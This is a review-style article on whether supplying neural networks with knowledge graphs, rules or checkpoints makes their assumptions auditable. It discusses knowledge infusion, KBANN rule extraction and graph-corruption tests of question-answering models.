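# Structured prior knowledge in neural networks, and whether it makes their assumptions auditable

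## What it means to audit the assumptions of a neural network

Structured prior knowledge is knowledge that people write down as facts, rules, named concepts or constraints and supply to a neural network in addition to its training data. *Informed Machine Learning* (2019), a survey of the field, defines such knowledge as existing before training and separately from the data. A hospital might supply a list of which disorders are subtypes of others, and a bank might require that a higher income never lowers a credit score. Researchers add this knowledge to make up for scarce data, raise accuracy or keep outputs within limits. Some also claim that outsiders can inspect part of what the network assumes, because that part is now in writing. But someone has to turn a written fact into numbers before a network can use it, and the method they choose affects what an outsider can still read afterwards.

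### Networks and knowledge graphs

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes a list of numbers (a vector) as input and passes it through a series of layers. A typical layer multiplies the incoming vector *x* by a matrix of weights *W*, adds a constant vector *b* and applies a simple non-linear function σ, which gives *h* = σ(*Wx* + *b*). The layers between the input and output are called hidden layers, and their outputs *h* are called hidden representations.

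Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce the training loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers on example data. The training program calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the loss, changes them all slightly, and repeats this many thousands of times, so nobody chooses the final values. If the network has come to treat any mention of insomnia as a sign of depression, that assumption is spread across many weights and can't be read from any one of them.

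Networks that handle language first turn each word into an embedding, a vector placed so that words with similar uses have similar vectors. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Transformers, the design behind today's language models, add attention, which computes for each pair of words in a text how much the representation of one should draw on the other. These values form a square table called the self-attention matrix.

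A knowledge graph stores facts as triples of the form (entity, relation, entity), such as (post-traumatic stress disorder, is-a, anxiety disorder), which is in the clinical vocabulary SNOMED CT. In *Knowledge Infused Learning (K-IL)*, Kursuncu, Gaur and Sheth (2019) describe such a graph as a model of a domain that both people and machines can read. A doctor can check a triple against a textbook, dispute it or delete it, but nobody can do that with a weight in a neural network.

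### The claim for knowledge infusion

Gaur, Faldu and Sheth (2020), in *Semantics of the Black-Box*, argue that injecting knowledge graphs makes deep networks interpretable and explainable. In one of their examples, the writer of a post complains that others insist on a diagnosis of depression, although manic episodes are not characteristic of depression. A pre-trained language network incorrectly answered that the writer had depression. Attention values can show which words weighed most in that answer, but they do not supply the missing medical fact. Gaur and colleagues consider prior knowledge necessary for explaining what a network predicts.

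Some writers distinguish interpretability from explainability, though many treat them as the same thing. Interpretability is the ability to discern a system's inner workings, including the patterns it has learned. Explainability is the ability to say, in terms people understand, why the system made a given prediction. In this usage, every explainable system must be interpretable, but an interpretable system may not be explainable.

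*Shades of Knowledge-Infused Learning for Enhancing Deep Learning* (2019) calls the injection of knowledge into a network "infusion" and sorts its forms by depth. Shallow infusion changes the network's input, for example by rebuilding word embeddings with terms from a medical vocabulary. Semi-deep infusion uses knowledge to steer the attention values or constrain the learning. Deep infusion puts knowledge into the hidden layers. As Dash, Chitlangia and colleagues describe it in *A Review of Some Techniques for Inclusion of Domain-Knowledge* (2021), deep infusion matches the abstraction of the knowledge to the layer that receives it.

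Kursuncu and colleagues propose a procedure for the deep kind. They first cut out the part of a knowledge graph that bears on the task. For each relevant pair of concepts *C<sub>i</sub>* and *C<sub>j</sub>* they combine the two embeddings with a measure *D<sub>ij</sub>* of the distance between the concepts in the graph, and they add up the results to get a knowledge embedding:

*K<sub>e</sub>* = Σ<sub>ij</sub> [*C<sub>i</sub>*, *C<sub>j</sub>*] ⊗ *D<sub>ij</sub>*

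Just before the output layer, the proposed procedure compares the last hidden representation *h<sub>T</sub>* with *K<sub>e</sub>* using the Kullback–Leibler divergence *D*<sub>KL</sub>, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. An additional training loss reduces *D*<sub>KL</sub>(*h<sub>T</sub>* ‖ *K<sub>e</sub>*), under the constraint that the last hidden layer ends up closer to the graph than the layer before it. An extra set of weights holds the correction and multiplies *h<sub>T</sub>* before it reaches the output layer. The paper is a position paper and does not test the procedure.

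Gaur and colleagues build on the same comparison to propose a way of inspecting the network. After each pass through the training data, a program would trace the graph through each layer's hidden embeddings and print the concepts and relations that the layer is learning. Where experts can supply a correct subgraph, the program would also measure how far the layer's concepts are from it and use that distance to adjust the layer. They present this as one possible architecture and report no experiments with it.

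It is doubtful that deep infusion would yield an audit. *K<sub>e</sub>* sums many triples into one vector, from which nobody can tell whether a particular triple was included. Even if a hidden layer is close to the graph, later layers may use whatever in *h<sub>T</sub>* does not resemble it. A later paper from the same programme, *Knowledge-intensive Language Understanding for Explainable AI* (Sheth, Gaur and colleagues, 2021), insists that the knowledge behind an explanation be explicit, as in a knowledge graph, and not implied by statistics or by a vector. Deep infusion converts explicit knowledge into the implicit kind. The result is entanglement, in which supplied knowledge and learned patterns share the same weights, so neither can be read or removed separately.

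Roy, Zi and colleagues (2023) defined the three depths exactly and tested them in *Knowledge-Infused Self Attention Transformers*. They took ready-made embeddings of the entries in two general-purpose graphs, ConceptNet and WordNet, and computed a correlation matrix from the inner product of each pair. The embeddings can then be added to a transformer's representations of words, and the correlation matrix to its self-attention matrix. The accuracies below are for XLNet, the best of the five language models they tried, on MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, and QQP, which tests whether two questions mean the same thing.

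| Depth | What goes in | MNLI | QQP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 72.3 | 74.79 |
| Shallow | Vectors, first block of layers | 75.3 | 76.11 |
| Semi-deep | Vectors and matrix, first block | 82.1 | 80.2 |
| Deep | Vectors and matrix, every block | 88.53 | 80.9 |

The gains are large, but Roy and colleagues warn against reading too much into such gains, because a transformer may score better by exploiting the additional parameters or fitting spurious patterns in the task, without using the knowledge. They therefore add a measure that combines accuracy on the tasks with the accuracy of the graph embeddings in predicting held-out triples. But a transformer that did well on the tasks while ignoring the embeddings would still score high on this measure if the embeddings preserved the graph well. Both tasks belong to GLUE, a standard collection of language tests. Two years earlier, Sheth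 and colleagues, including Roy, had written that GLUE does not test whether a model can use knowledge. The experiments also lack a perturbation test, which would supply a scrambled or false graph and check whether the answers change as they should.

### The clinical interviews

The programme's healthcare example is the automatic summary of interviews between patients and clinicians. *Knowledge-Infused Abstractive Summarization of Clinical Diagnostic Interviews* (Gaur, Aribandi and colleagues, 2021) describes it in full. The study used 184 transcripts in which Ellie, an animated interviewer controlled by a human operator, asked people about their lives and mental health. The prior knowledge came from the PHQ-9, a nine-item depression questionnaire that other researchers had turned into a lexicon of phrases under nine signals, including disturbed sleep, loss of energy, feelings of worthlessness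 and suicidal thoughts.

The lexicon first filters out small talk about where the patient grew up but keeps a remark such as "nobody likes me", even if the patient makes it only once. It is then used to adjust a set of word embeddings so that clinically relevant words move closer together. The similarity of "feeling" and "lethargic", for example, rises from 0.39 to 0.86. Each word's score is its highest similarity with any term in the lexicon. Finally, an integer linear program, which makes yes-or-no choices to maximise an objective under constraints, picks the summary's sentences. Its objective rewards informativeness, linguistic quality (which includes the lexicon scores) and brevity.

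The summaries were about seven sentences long, from interviews that averaged 58. The method scored 10.65 on ROUGE-2 recall, the share of word pairs in a reference text that reappear in the summary, while the same kind of solver without the lexicon scored 4.09. No human-written summaries existed, so the reference was the transcripts after filtering with the lexicon. This weakens the comparison, because a method that favours the lexicon's words was bound to score higher against that reference. Four psychiatrists who rated the summaries of 25 patients saw a much smaller advantage of 2.6% on good questions and 4.1% on meaningful answers. One of the four leaned towards the version without the lexicon.

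One error in the study is more useful to an auditor than the scores. Ellie asked a patient about a diagnosis of post-traumatic stress disorder, and the patient said no. The patient answered "hmm recently" to a different question, about seeing a professional for an anxiety disorder. The summary paired that answer with the question about post-traumatic stress. The cause was the SNOMED CT link between the two disorders. Post-traumatic stress disorder is a kind of anxiety disorder, but a person can have an anxiety disorder without having post-traumatic stress disorder. The lexicon recorded that the disorders were related but not which was a kind of the other. The 2020 article had presented this interchange of answers as part of how the method works. In the 2021 study, Gaur and colleagues concede that it could be a limitation and leave it to clinicians to catch.

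This is good evidence for a modest version of the claim. The faulty assumption was in a file that an outsider could read, the error could be traced to it, and someone could restore the hierarchy and rerun the program. But a solver with a written objective chose the sentences, not a deep network, and the study lists the absence of transformer models among its limitations. The example therefore provides little evidence about graphs absorbed into hidden layers. In a review of the wider field the same year, Dash and colleagues wrote that deep networks that identify true causal connections from supplied concepts "remain elusive".

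### Explanation and audit

Gaur and colleagues ask that explanations be both faithful and plausible. A faithful explanation describes what produced the output. A plausible one convinces people, but may be false. Suppose a network predicts depression from the length of a patient's pauses, and an attached tool explains the prediction by listing the PHQ-9 phrases in the transcript. A psychiatrist would find the list plausible, but it would be unfaithful. An explanation can also be faithful but implausible. "The program treated anxiety disorder and post-traumatic stress disorder as the same thing" is a faithful account of the error above, though the reasoning it describes is medically wrong. Knowledge graphs put explanations into the expert's own vocabulary, which almost automatically makes them more plausible and so makes unfaithful ones harder to notice.

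Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, define an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation, typically against standards fixed in advance. Auditability is a system's capacity to undergo one, and it depends on documentation, traceable data and access to logs as much as on the model. They argue that explanations help but that a system can be auditable without being explainable. They also note that outsiders do not regard a company's internal audits as credible and independent, so the extent of an external auditor's access matters. "Auditable" has a narrower meaning when applied to a network's assumptions. It means that an outsider with stated access can establish what the network assumes and test whether it acts on those assumptions. An explanation generated by the developer's own software does not meet that standard until somebody has tested it.

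### Readable checkpoints during inference

Yang (2026), in *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, centres the case for built-in knowledge on people's ability to intervene in a model's computation. He is concerned with language models that act as agents, where an output may be a payment or a medical decision and an explanation after the fact comes too late. He calls a model generatively interpretable if its inference pass, the computation from an input to one unit of output such as the next word, exposes intermediate checkpoints that people can understand without an external tool to assign their meaning. The rest of the computation must also depend on these checkpoints, so that changing a checkpoint's value changes what follows.

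His example is a system that handles a customer's refund request. The refund amount is a checkpoint, and an auditor inspects it and intervenes if necessary, because errors there cost the company money.

Yang calls this the minimal commitment that suffices for auditing large language models. He argues that tools that reconstruct a model's reasoning afterwards fail because the unsafe output already exists. Chain-of-thought, the text in which a language model sets out intermediate steps, consists of words that earlier passes have already produced. An auditor can reject those words but cannot trace them to the computation responsible, and the studies Yang cites found that such text does not faithfully reflect that computation. A single checkpoint shows only one point in a process with many steps, so it cannot reveal which step went wrong. Yang also draws on Poggio's theoretical result that any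 efficiently computable function can be composed of simpler functions, each with few inputs. This is the weakest part of the argument, because the existence of a decomposition does not show that a trained network follows it, or that its parts correspond to anything people have a name for.

Yang argues against a stronger commitment, making a model readable throughout like a decision tree, because it would limit the model's capacity. Language models represent far more concepts than their vectors have dimensions by assigning concepts to directions that are nearly at right angles. The number of such directions grows exponentially with the dimension. If each direction had to carry exactly one readable concept, the number of concepts could grow only linearly. The argument is persuasive for general-purpose language models but weak for a network with twenty inputs and one narrow task. Yang himself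 cites work in which a fully interpretable model for a specific domain performed better.

The proposal has not yet been fully implemented. Most existing systems of the kind he favours combine a small neural component with rules for one narrow task, and he lists the lack of a general-purpose symbolic vocabulary as an open problem. He says that Cyc, a project that began building such a vocabulary by hand in the 1980s, has paused.

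### Four questions for any network with supplied knowledge

Yang's definition covers whether a checkpoint is readable and whether the output depends on it, but not whether the checkpoint's name is accurate or whether the output also depends on other things. An audit of assumptions has to check all four, and the refund example shows how a network can pass some of these checks and fail others.

1. **Is the assumption written where an outsider can read it?** The refund policy may be a rule in a file, or it may exist only as a tendency in the weights. A rule that the developer keeps secret also fails here.
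2. **Does the output depend on it as stated?** If an auditor changes the refund amount from 40 dollars to zero, the payment should fall to zero. If the auditor rewrites the policy, the amounts should follow the new text. Only a perturbation test of this sort can settle the matter.
3. **Do its symbols mean what their names say?** The variable called "refund amount" might hold what the company owes, or merely what the customer demanded. The two coincide in most cases, so correct payments do not prove that the grounding, the link between a symbol and the thing it names, is right. Researchers call it a reasoning shortcut when a network satisfies the supplied rules with the wrong meanings.
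4. **Does anything unstated also drive the output?** The payment may respond to the refund amount and also to the customer's tone or postcode. Such influence can bypass the checkpoint, or it can travel inside the checkpoint's own value, which then carries more information than its name admits (leakage).

### Where knowledge can enter

The answers depend heavily on where the knowledge goes in. Dash and colleagues distinguish changes to the input data, to the loss and to the model, meaning its structure or its parameters. *Explainable Machine Learning with Prior Knowledge* (2021) adds a stage after training. Together they give five places:

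- **The input.** Designers add facts to the data, for example a feature that equals 1 if a molecule has three fused benzene rings, or triples written out as text beside a question.
- **The training loss.** A penalty makes violations of a rule costly during training. This is a soft constraint: the trained network can still break the rule, and Dash and colleagues caution against relying on it in safety-critical uses.
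- **The structure.** The layout of units and connections mirrors the knowledge, or a specially built output layer rules out forbidden answers. In the second case the constraint is hard, because no setting of the weights can violate it.
- **The weights.** Designers set initial values from written rules, or train facts into the network until it reproduces them.
- **The finished output.** The knowledge stays outside the network, and a separate program compares each output with it and corrects or rejects what does not fit.

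## Rules written into network weights and extracted again

Weights seem the hardest to audit of the five places where knowledge can enter a network, because nobody can read an assumption off a weight. In the early 1990s, Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik at the University of Wisconsin tried to address this problem with KBANN (Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks). One program translates written rules into a network, training on examples corrects those rules, and a second program turns the trained weights back into rules. How much an auditor learns depends on how closely the extracted rules describe the trained network.

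### From rules to weights

Towell and Shavlik (1994), in *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks*, give every condition and every conclusion in the rules its own unit, an element of the network that outputs a single number. A unit takes the usual weighted sum of its inputs (inputs *x<sub>i</sub>*, weights *w<sub>i</sub>*), subtracts a threshold *θ* and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1:

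*a* = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(Σ*w<sub>i</sub>x<sub>i</sub>* − *θ*)</sup>)

An output near 1 means that the conclusion is true, and an output near 0 means that it is false.

For an "and" rule, the program sets the weight of each ordinary condition to *ω* and of each negated condition to −*ω*. The threshold is (*P* − ½)*ω*, where *P* is the number of ordinary conditions. Towell and Shavlik found that *ω* = 4 works well. With that value, the rule "A if B, C and D, but not E" gets a threshold of 10. When B, C and D are true and E is false, the weighted inputs sum to 12 and the unit outputs 0.88. If E is also true, they sum to 8 and the output drops to 0.12. For an "or" rule, the threshold is *ω*/2, which is 2 here, so any one condition is enough to exceed it.

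KBANN adds intermediate units when the rules for a conclusion mix "and" with "or". If A follows from B and C together, or from D and E together, KBANN creates one unit for each rule and joins the two units with "or". If all four conditions fed directly into A, a threshold low enough for B and C to activate A would also let B and D activate it, which neither rule allows.

The program then adds inputs that experts consider relevant but the rules leave out. It also adds links of weight zero between all units in neighbouring layers and shifts every weight by a tiny random amount. Until training begins, the network gives the same answers as the rules, so the rule file fully describes the network's assumptions.

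### One rule before and after a training step

Towell and Shavlik's main test was to recognise promoters, short stretches of DNA just before a gene where the protein that starts copying the gene attaches. DNA is a string of the letters A, G, T and C, and the protein binds at two sites, about 10 and 35 letters before the gene. One supplied rule, "contact if minus-35 and minus-10", means that the protein makes contact if both sites have the right letters. A separate group of rules, called conformation, describes the twist of the DNA.

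In the network, the contact unit has a weight of 4 from each site and a threshold of 6. One of the added links connects the conformation unit to it with a weight of about zero. Suppose a training example has the right minus-10 site and conformation but not the right minus-35 site, and contact should still be true. The unit's output is 0.12 and the target is 1, so the error is 0.88.

If contact is treated as the network's final output, training changes each weight by the learning rate times the error times the link's input, and lowers the threshold by the learning rate times the error. With a learning rate of 1, which is large but makes the effect easy to see, the minus-10 weight rises to 4.88, the conformation weight rises to 0.88 and the threshold falls to 5.12. The minus-35 weight stays at 4 because its input was zero.

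| Conditions that are true | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|
| Minus-35 and minus-10 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Minus-10 and conformation | 0.12 | 0.66 |
| Minus-35 and conformation | 0.12 | 0.44 |
| Minus-10 only | 0.12 | 0.44 |
| Minus-35 only | 0.12 | 0.25 |

With a cut-off at 0.5, the unit now follows a different rule, which requires minus-10 and either of the other two. Some of its outputs are close to a half, so they pass a partial signal to the next unit, which rules with only true or false conclusions cannot express. The unit is still labelled "contact", although it now responds partly to the twist of the DNA.

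The real promoter network had about 3,000 links, and training could show it each example hundreds of times. Each weight can be interpreted only together with the threshold and the other weights on the same unit, and many tiny weights can together change a decision. Someone who had kept the starting weights could calculate how far each had moved, but this would not reveal what rule the unit now follows. In their 1994 article, Towell and Shavlik list as a limitation that people cannot understand the concepts KBANN learns.

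They describe two ways of limiting the drift. A user can mark a rule as definitional, which freezes its weights and blocks any additional links into its unit. Such a rule stays readable and true of its own unit, but it is not a hard constraint on the answer, because training can still change what later units do with it. The other way is to add a penalty to the training loss for moving weights from their starting values:

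*λ* Σ<sub>i</sub> (*ω<sub>i</sub>* − *ω*<sub>init,i</sub>)² / (1 + (*ω<sub>i</sub>* − *ω*<sub>init,i</sub>)²)

Each term levels off at 1, so the penalty does little to stop a large change. Moving one weight from 4 to −4, which turns a condition into its opposite, adds slightly less to the penalty than moving two weights by 1 each. The experiments in the article did not use the penalty.

### Two ways to extract rules

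*Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1993) compares two extraction methods. Both assume that every unit is almost fully on or off, and that training has not greatly changed what each unit stands for. The first assumption lets a program treat a unit as a true-or-false rule, and the second lets it reuse the units' original names.

The older method, SUBSET, searches each unit for sets of inputs whose weights are enough to exceed the threshold regardless of the other inputs' values. Each such set becomes a rule. The number of possible sets doubles with every additional link, so practical versions have to limit the search. The rules are also repetitive. If B, C and D have equal weights and E has the same weight with a minus sign, SUBSET may produce four rules that could be written as one, "A if at least 3 of B, C, D and not-E".

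Towell and Shavlik designed their own method, MofN, to look for rules of this "M of N" form directly. It has six steps:

1. Cluster the links into each unit by weight, merging the closest clusters until none are within 0.25 of each other.
2. Replace every weight in a cluster with the cluster's average.
3. Drop clusters that can't affect whether the unit exceeds its threshold, and then those that no training example needs.
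4. Freeze the weights and retrain the thresholds, with a steeper curve that pushes each unit's output closer to 0 or 1.
5. Write each unit as a rule with weights and a threshold.
6. Where possible, replace the weights with plain counts.

Towell and Shavlik, in *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, illustrate rule extraction with a unit Z that has seven inputs and a threshold of 10.9. Clustering and averaging leave three links of weight 6.1, from A, C and F, and four of weight 1.1. One strong link plus all four weak ones gives 10.5, which is below the threshold, while two strong links alone give 12.2. The weak links therefore never affect whether Z activates, and the rule is "Z if 2 of A, C and F".

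Steps 2 to 4 change the network, so the rules written in step 5 describe the altered network exactly but only approximate the original. The second part of step 3 is a particular problem for an auditor. A group of links that no training example needs may still determine the answer for an unusual input, and the extracted rules will leave out its effect.

### The DNA tests

The promoter data consisted of 53 promoters and 53 other sequences, each 57 letters long. The 14 supplied rules came from the biological literature and were so strict that they rejected every promoter, so they classified only half the sequences correctly. The other task was finding splice junctions, the boundaries between the stretches of DNA that a cell keeps when it makes a protein and those it cuts out. Towell and Shavlik used 1,000 of 3,190 sequences, each 60 letters long, about half of which had no boundary at the centre.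 The 21 supplied rules classified 61% correctly, mostly by answering "neither".

Training improved on both sets of rules. After learning from 80 promoter examples, KBANN had an error rate of 7.5% on new ones, against 14.2% for FOCL, a system that revises written rules directly. The rules that MofN extracted were about as accurate as the network. They were significantly better on promoters than those from SUBSET and from three methods that work on rules or decision trees without a neural network. They did no better on splice junctions than C4.5, a decision-tree program that received no prior knowledge. For that task, an organisation could have obtained readable rules of similar accuracy without training a network.

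The two extraction methods, SUBSET and MofN, produced very different numbers of rules. SUBSET produced 322 rules with 1,582 conditions for promoters, and 364 rules with 1,072 conditions for splice junctions. MofN produced fewer rules than the experts had supplied, with about the same total number of conditions. It extracted nine rules from a promoter network trained on all the examples.

Towell and Shavlik judged comprehensibility by comparing these counts with those for the supplied rules and by reading the extracted rules. They did not test whether biologists could use them. The counts also leave out the last step, simplification, which can split one rule into as many as five. They call the promoter rules "somewhat murky", as one of the rules for the minus-10 site illustrates. The supplied rule required particular letters in four positions. In the extracted version, each of those letters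 scores 3.8 and the total has to exceed 10, so three of the four are normally enough. But if the other three are present and an A replaces the first, the rule subtracts 3 and the site fails. A G in the same place adds 3. A biologist could follow this, and Towell and Shavlik point out that it resembles the scoring tables biologists already use, but working out what the rule accepts takes arithmetic.

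The extracted promoter rules no longer include conformation. An auditor who had read only the supplied rules would have concluded that the network requires the right twist in the DNA, but training had removed that requirement. Other rule-learning systems also dropped the conformation rules or rarely used them, so the change probably reflects the data and not a quirk of the extraction. The best argument for extracting rules is that training can make the supplied rules a false description of the network, as it did here.

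### Where the rules and the network disagree

Towell and Shavlik also measured fidelity, the share of examples on which the extracted rules and the network give the same answer. MofN's fidelity was 93% on splice junctions and 99% on promoters. They measured it on the training examples, where agreement should be easiest because the extraction used them to decide which links to keep.

The rules agreed with the network much less often when the network was wrong. In those cases they gave the network's answer only 31% of the time for splice junctions and 10% for promoters, though the promoter figure must rest on few cases because the networks made few mistakes in training. A promoter example has only two possible answers, so the rules were right whenever they disagreed with a mistaken network. That helps a biologist who wants better rules, but it is a problem for an auditor looking for the network's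 errors, because the rules do not reproduce most of those errors.

A test with artificial data shows the same thing more clearly, because the correct rules were known. The MONK's problems ask a program to classify 432 imaginary figures by features such as head shape and jacket colour. Towell and Shavlik gave networks deliberately damaged versions of the correct rules, trained the networks on growing numbers of examples, and recorded how many the network and the extracted rules each needed to classify all 432 figures correctly. In all but one of the settings they plotted, the extracted MofN rules needed fewer examples than the network. When the rules first became fully correct, the network still made mistakes because chance patterns in the training data had affected its weak links, which the extraction removed. An auditor reading the correct rules would therefore have approved a network that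 did not always follow them.

If the extracted rules were used in place of the network, it would no longer matter whether they describe the network. On both DNA tasks, this would not have measurably reduced accuracy.

The network's accuracy is a poor guide to whether the supplied rules were right, because flawed rules can also improve it. In the 1994 experiments, Towell and Shavlik deliberately damaged the promoter rules. When they added one irrelevant condition for every two original ones, the network still did better on new examples than an ordinary network without rules. It fell behind only after they had negated about 30% of the conditions.

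### When the rule set is incomplete

Extraction can reuse the original names only if the units keep their meanings during training. Towell and Shavlik examined trained networks and report that the meanings are usually quite stable, but they give no measurement of this. They explain that the meanings can change greatly if the rules lack a term that the task requires, because training makes existing units represent the missing term.

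Opitz and Shavlik (1993), in *Heuristically Expanding Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, found that when a network's initial rules are incomplete, it does poorly on new examples, and training can corrupt rules that were correct at the start. Suppose a lender's rules cover income and existing debt but leave out job security. Training might then change the "low debt" unit so that it also reflects job security, and an auditor who relied on the unit's name would misread it. Written rules about a real task are almost never complete, so this problem is likely to be the norm.

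Opitz and Shavlik's program, TopGen, finds places where the network needs more capacity and adds units there, much as a person might add a missing rule. The existing units then have less to account for, but the new ones have no names because nobody wrote rules for them. Towell, Craven and Shavlik (1991) had this problem in *Constructive Induction in Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* when they added units to the splice-junction network and could label each one only by the stretch of DNA it covered. The new units were also less likely to be clearly on or off, and some needed a steeper activation curve during training before rules could be extracted. The rules for these units were short and fairly consistent, with 14 of the 20 conditions in a typical set appearing in at least six of nine other training runs. A biologist could see which DNA letters such a unit responds to, but would still have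 to work out what, if anything, it detects.

### Larger networks

Towell and Shavlik restricted their method to networks that start from rules, because networks with random starting weights violate its assumptions. The older search also scales poorly. Towell and Shavlik report that when Saito and Nakano applied it to a medical network in 1988, they extracted more than 400 rules for one of the 23 outputs, even though they allowed at most four conditions per rule.

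MofN scales better, since its running time grows roughly with the cube of the number of links into a unit. For today's large language models, the main obstacle is less running time than the lack of unit names to reuse, because these models start from random weights. If they store concepts as directions across many units, as Yang describes, a single unit contributes to many concepts at once. A program could still print a rule for every unit, but nobody could name the things in its conditions or conclusion. The same obstacle applies to facts that developers train into a language model's weights, because no unit is reserved for any one fact.

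## Question-answering models that read a knowledge graph

Some question-answering models keep the knowledge graph in a file, outside the weights, and a program looks up the relevant part for each question. Training changes how the model uses the facts but not the facts themselves, so an outsider can always read them. It is harder to tell whether the model's answers depend on these facts. When researchers tested this in 2020 by corrupting the graph, accuracy barely changed in several cases.

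### How the models combine text and graph

This work mainly uses two multiple-choice tests. CommonsenseQA has 12,102 questions with five options each, written around entities in the knowledge graph ConceptNet. OpenBookQA has 5,957 questions on elementary science with four options each. The models use ConceptNet for both tests, and it contains about 800,000 entities and 2.5 million triples.

Feng, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Multi-Hop Relational Reasoning for Knowledge-Aware Question Answering*, present a model called MHGRN (multi-hop graph relation network). It scores each option in four steps:

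1. **Text encoder.** A pre-trained language model reads the question joined to the option and outputs a vector *s*.
2. **Subgraph.** A program finds the ConceptNet entities that the question and the option mention. It adds every entity on a two-step path between any pair of them and keeps all the links among these entities.
3. **Graph encoder.** A graph neural network turns the subgraph into a second vector, *g*. Each entity starts with its own embedding and sends it along paths to other entities. On the way, the network multiplies the embedding by a weight matrix for each relation it passes.
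4. **Combined score.** A small ordinary network (MLP) reads both vectors, joined end to end, and outputs the option's plausibility: *ρ* = MLP(*s* ⊕ *g*). The model answers with the highest-scoring option.

Training adjusts all of these parts together, guided only by the right answers. Chan, Xu and colleagues (2021) point out in *SalKG* that nobody explicitly teaches such a model which parts of the graph to use. The model can also answer from *s* alone. RoBERTa-large, the text encoder in Feng and colleagues' main experiments, gets 68.7% of the CommonsenseQA test questions right without a graph, and MHGRN gets 71.1%.

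*QA-GNN* (Yasunaga, Ren and colleagues, 2021) connects the text and the graph more closely. It adds a node for the question and the option to the subgraph, and links that node to the entities the text mentions. The language model rates how relevant each entity is, and the program keeps the 200 best. Five layers then pass information back and forth between the text node and the rest of the graph, and a final network computes the score. QA-GNN answers 73.4% of the same questions correctly.

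### Attention paths as explanations

*Semantics of the Black-Box* claims that knowledge graphs make networks explainable, and the designers of these models make similar claims. *KagNet* (2019), which describes an earlier model of the same kind, presents explicit knowledge as a way to make a model's behaviour more transparent. Feng and colleagues write that graphs could allow "interpretable and trustworthy predictions" because they make the knowledge explicit. They give the path child → at location → classroom → synonym → schoolroom as an example of evidence for the answer "schoolroom".

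MHGRN's explanations come from its attention weights. After the model has answered, a program picks the answer entity and the path length with the highest weights, and then the highest-weighted path of that length that ends at that entity. For a path from entity *j* to entity *i* through relations *r*<sub>1</sub> to *r<sub>k</sub>*, the weight is proportional to

exp( *f*(type of *j*) + Σ<sub>t</sub> *δ*(*r<sub>t</sub>*) + Σ<sub>t</sub> *τ*(*r<sub>t</sub>*, *r*<sub>t+1</sub>) + *f′*(type of *i*) )

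Training sets the functions *f*, *δ*, *τ* and *f′*, and all of them except *τ* also depend on the question's text. An entity's type records only whether the question mentions it, the option mentions it, or neither does. The formula therefore gives the same weight to any two paths that have the same relations and the same types of endpoint. The path from "child" through "classroom" would get the same weight as one from "desk" through any other entity, if the relations matched. The embedding passed along the path depends on where the path starts but not on the entities in between, so "classroom" contributes only the existence of the path, even though it looks like a step in an argument.

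Yasunaga and colleagues explain QA-GNN's answers by following its strongest attention weights. For one question, these lead from "elevator" and "basement" to "building" and then to "office building", the model's answer. They also reword some questions. Asked what a round brush is an example of if it is not used for hair, QA-GNN answers "art supply". Without the "not", its attention shifts to "hair" and it answers "hair brush". On CommonsenseQA questions with negation, it scores 58.8%, compared with 54.2% for the text encoder alone and 55.1% for a version without links between the text node and the graph.

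The negation results are better evidence than a few well-chosen paths, because they show that joining text and graph improves the answers. But Yasunaga and colleagues changed only the questions, so these tests cannot show whether the model would detect a false fact in the graph.

### Five ways to corrupt a graph

Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, ran the missing perturbation test. They trained MHGRN and a simpler path-based model, RN, on the true graph, using a smaller text encoder, BERT-Base. They then froze the weights, corrupted the whole graph and reran the test questions. If a model uses facts as people do, its accuracy should fall towards that of a model without a graph.

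They corrupted the graph in five ways:

- **Relation swapping** picks two triples at random and exchanges their relations.
- **Relation replacement** gives a triple the relation that makes it least likely to be true.
- **Edge rewiring** replaces the second entity in a triple with one that has no direct link to the first.
- **Edge deletion** removes triples until only ten remain in the entire graph.
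- **Learned replacement** uses reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. A program changes relations and receives a reward when the model's answers stay accurate, but it may choose only from the relations that make each triple least plausible.

Raman and colleagues measured the damage with three similarity scores. The first compares meaning. A separate model trained on the original graph estimates how likely each triple in the corrupted graph is to belong in the original, and the score is the average estimate. The other two compare structure, one by how many links each entity has and the other by how tightly its neighbours cluster, which is the share of possible triangles through the entity that exist. Each structural score is 1/(1 + *d*), where *d* is the distance between the two graphs on that property.

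None of the measures is reliable alone. After deletion, the graph scores 0.92 for meaning on OpenBookQA, almost the same as the original graph's 0.93, because the ten remaining triples are true. Structural similarity is below 0.2 for every corruption on both tests. But the clustering measure treats each relation type separately, so swapping and both kinds of replacement can lower it by changing labels, without moving any connections.

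The table gives MHGRN's accuracy in per cent and the similarity in meaning. The first row is for a separate model that never had a graph. For the last row, Raman and colleagues left the graph unchanged but replaced the vector *g* with zeros, so that nothing from the graph could affect the final score.

| Graph at test time | OpenBookQA | Similarity | CommonsenseQA | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
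| None, in training or testing | 62.0 | – | 53.4 | – |
| Original | 68.0 | 0.93 | 57.2 | 0.94 |
| Relations swapped | 67.3 | 0.86 | 53.4 | 0.83 |
| Relations replaced | 67.6 | 0.27 | 52.2 | 0.33 |
| Edges rewired | 67.0 | 0.62 | 52.2 | 0.51 |
| All but ten edges deleted | 67.6 | 0.92 | 51.0 | 0.93 |
| Learned replacement | 67.7 | 0.25 | 55.5 | 0.31 |
| Graph vector set to zero | 66.4 | – | 54.0 | – |

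On OpenBookQA, no corruption of the graph lowers MHGRN's accuracy by more than one percentage point. Deleting nearly the whole graph lowers it by 0.4 points, or two questions in a test set of only 500. Someone reading ConceptNet would therefore learn almost nothing about why MHGRN answers these questions as it does.

On CommonsenseQA, by contrast, all four simple corruptions remove the graph's benefit, and deletion makes the model less accurate than one that never had a graph. Accuracy also declines gradually. With relation replacement, it falls to the no-graph level once about 60% of the triples are false. The model therefore does use the graph's contents on this test. RN shows the same contrast between the two tests.

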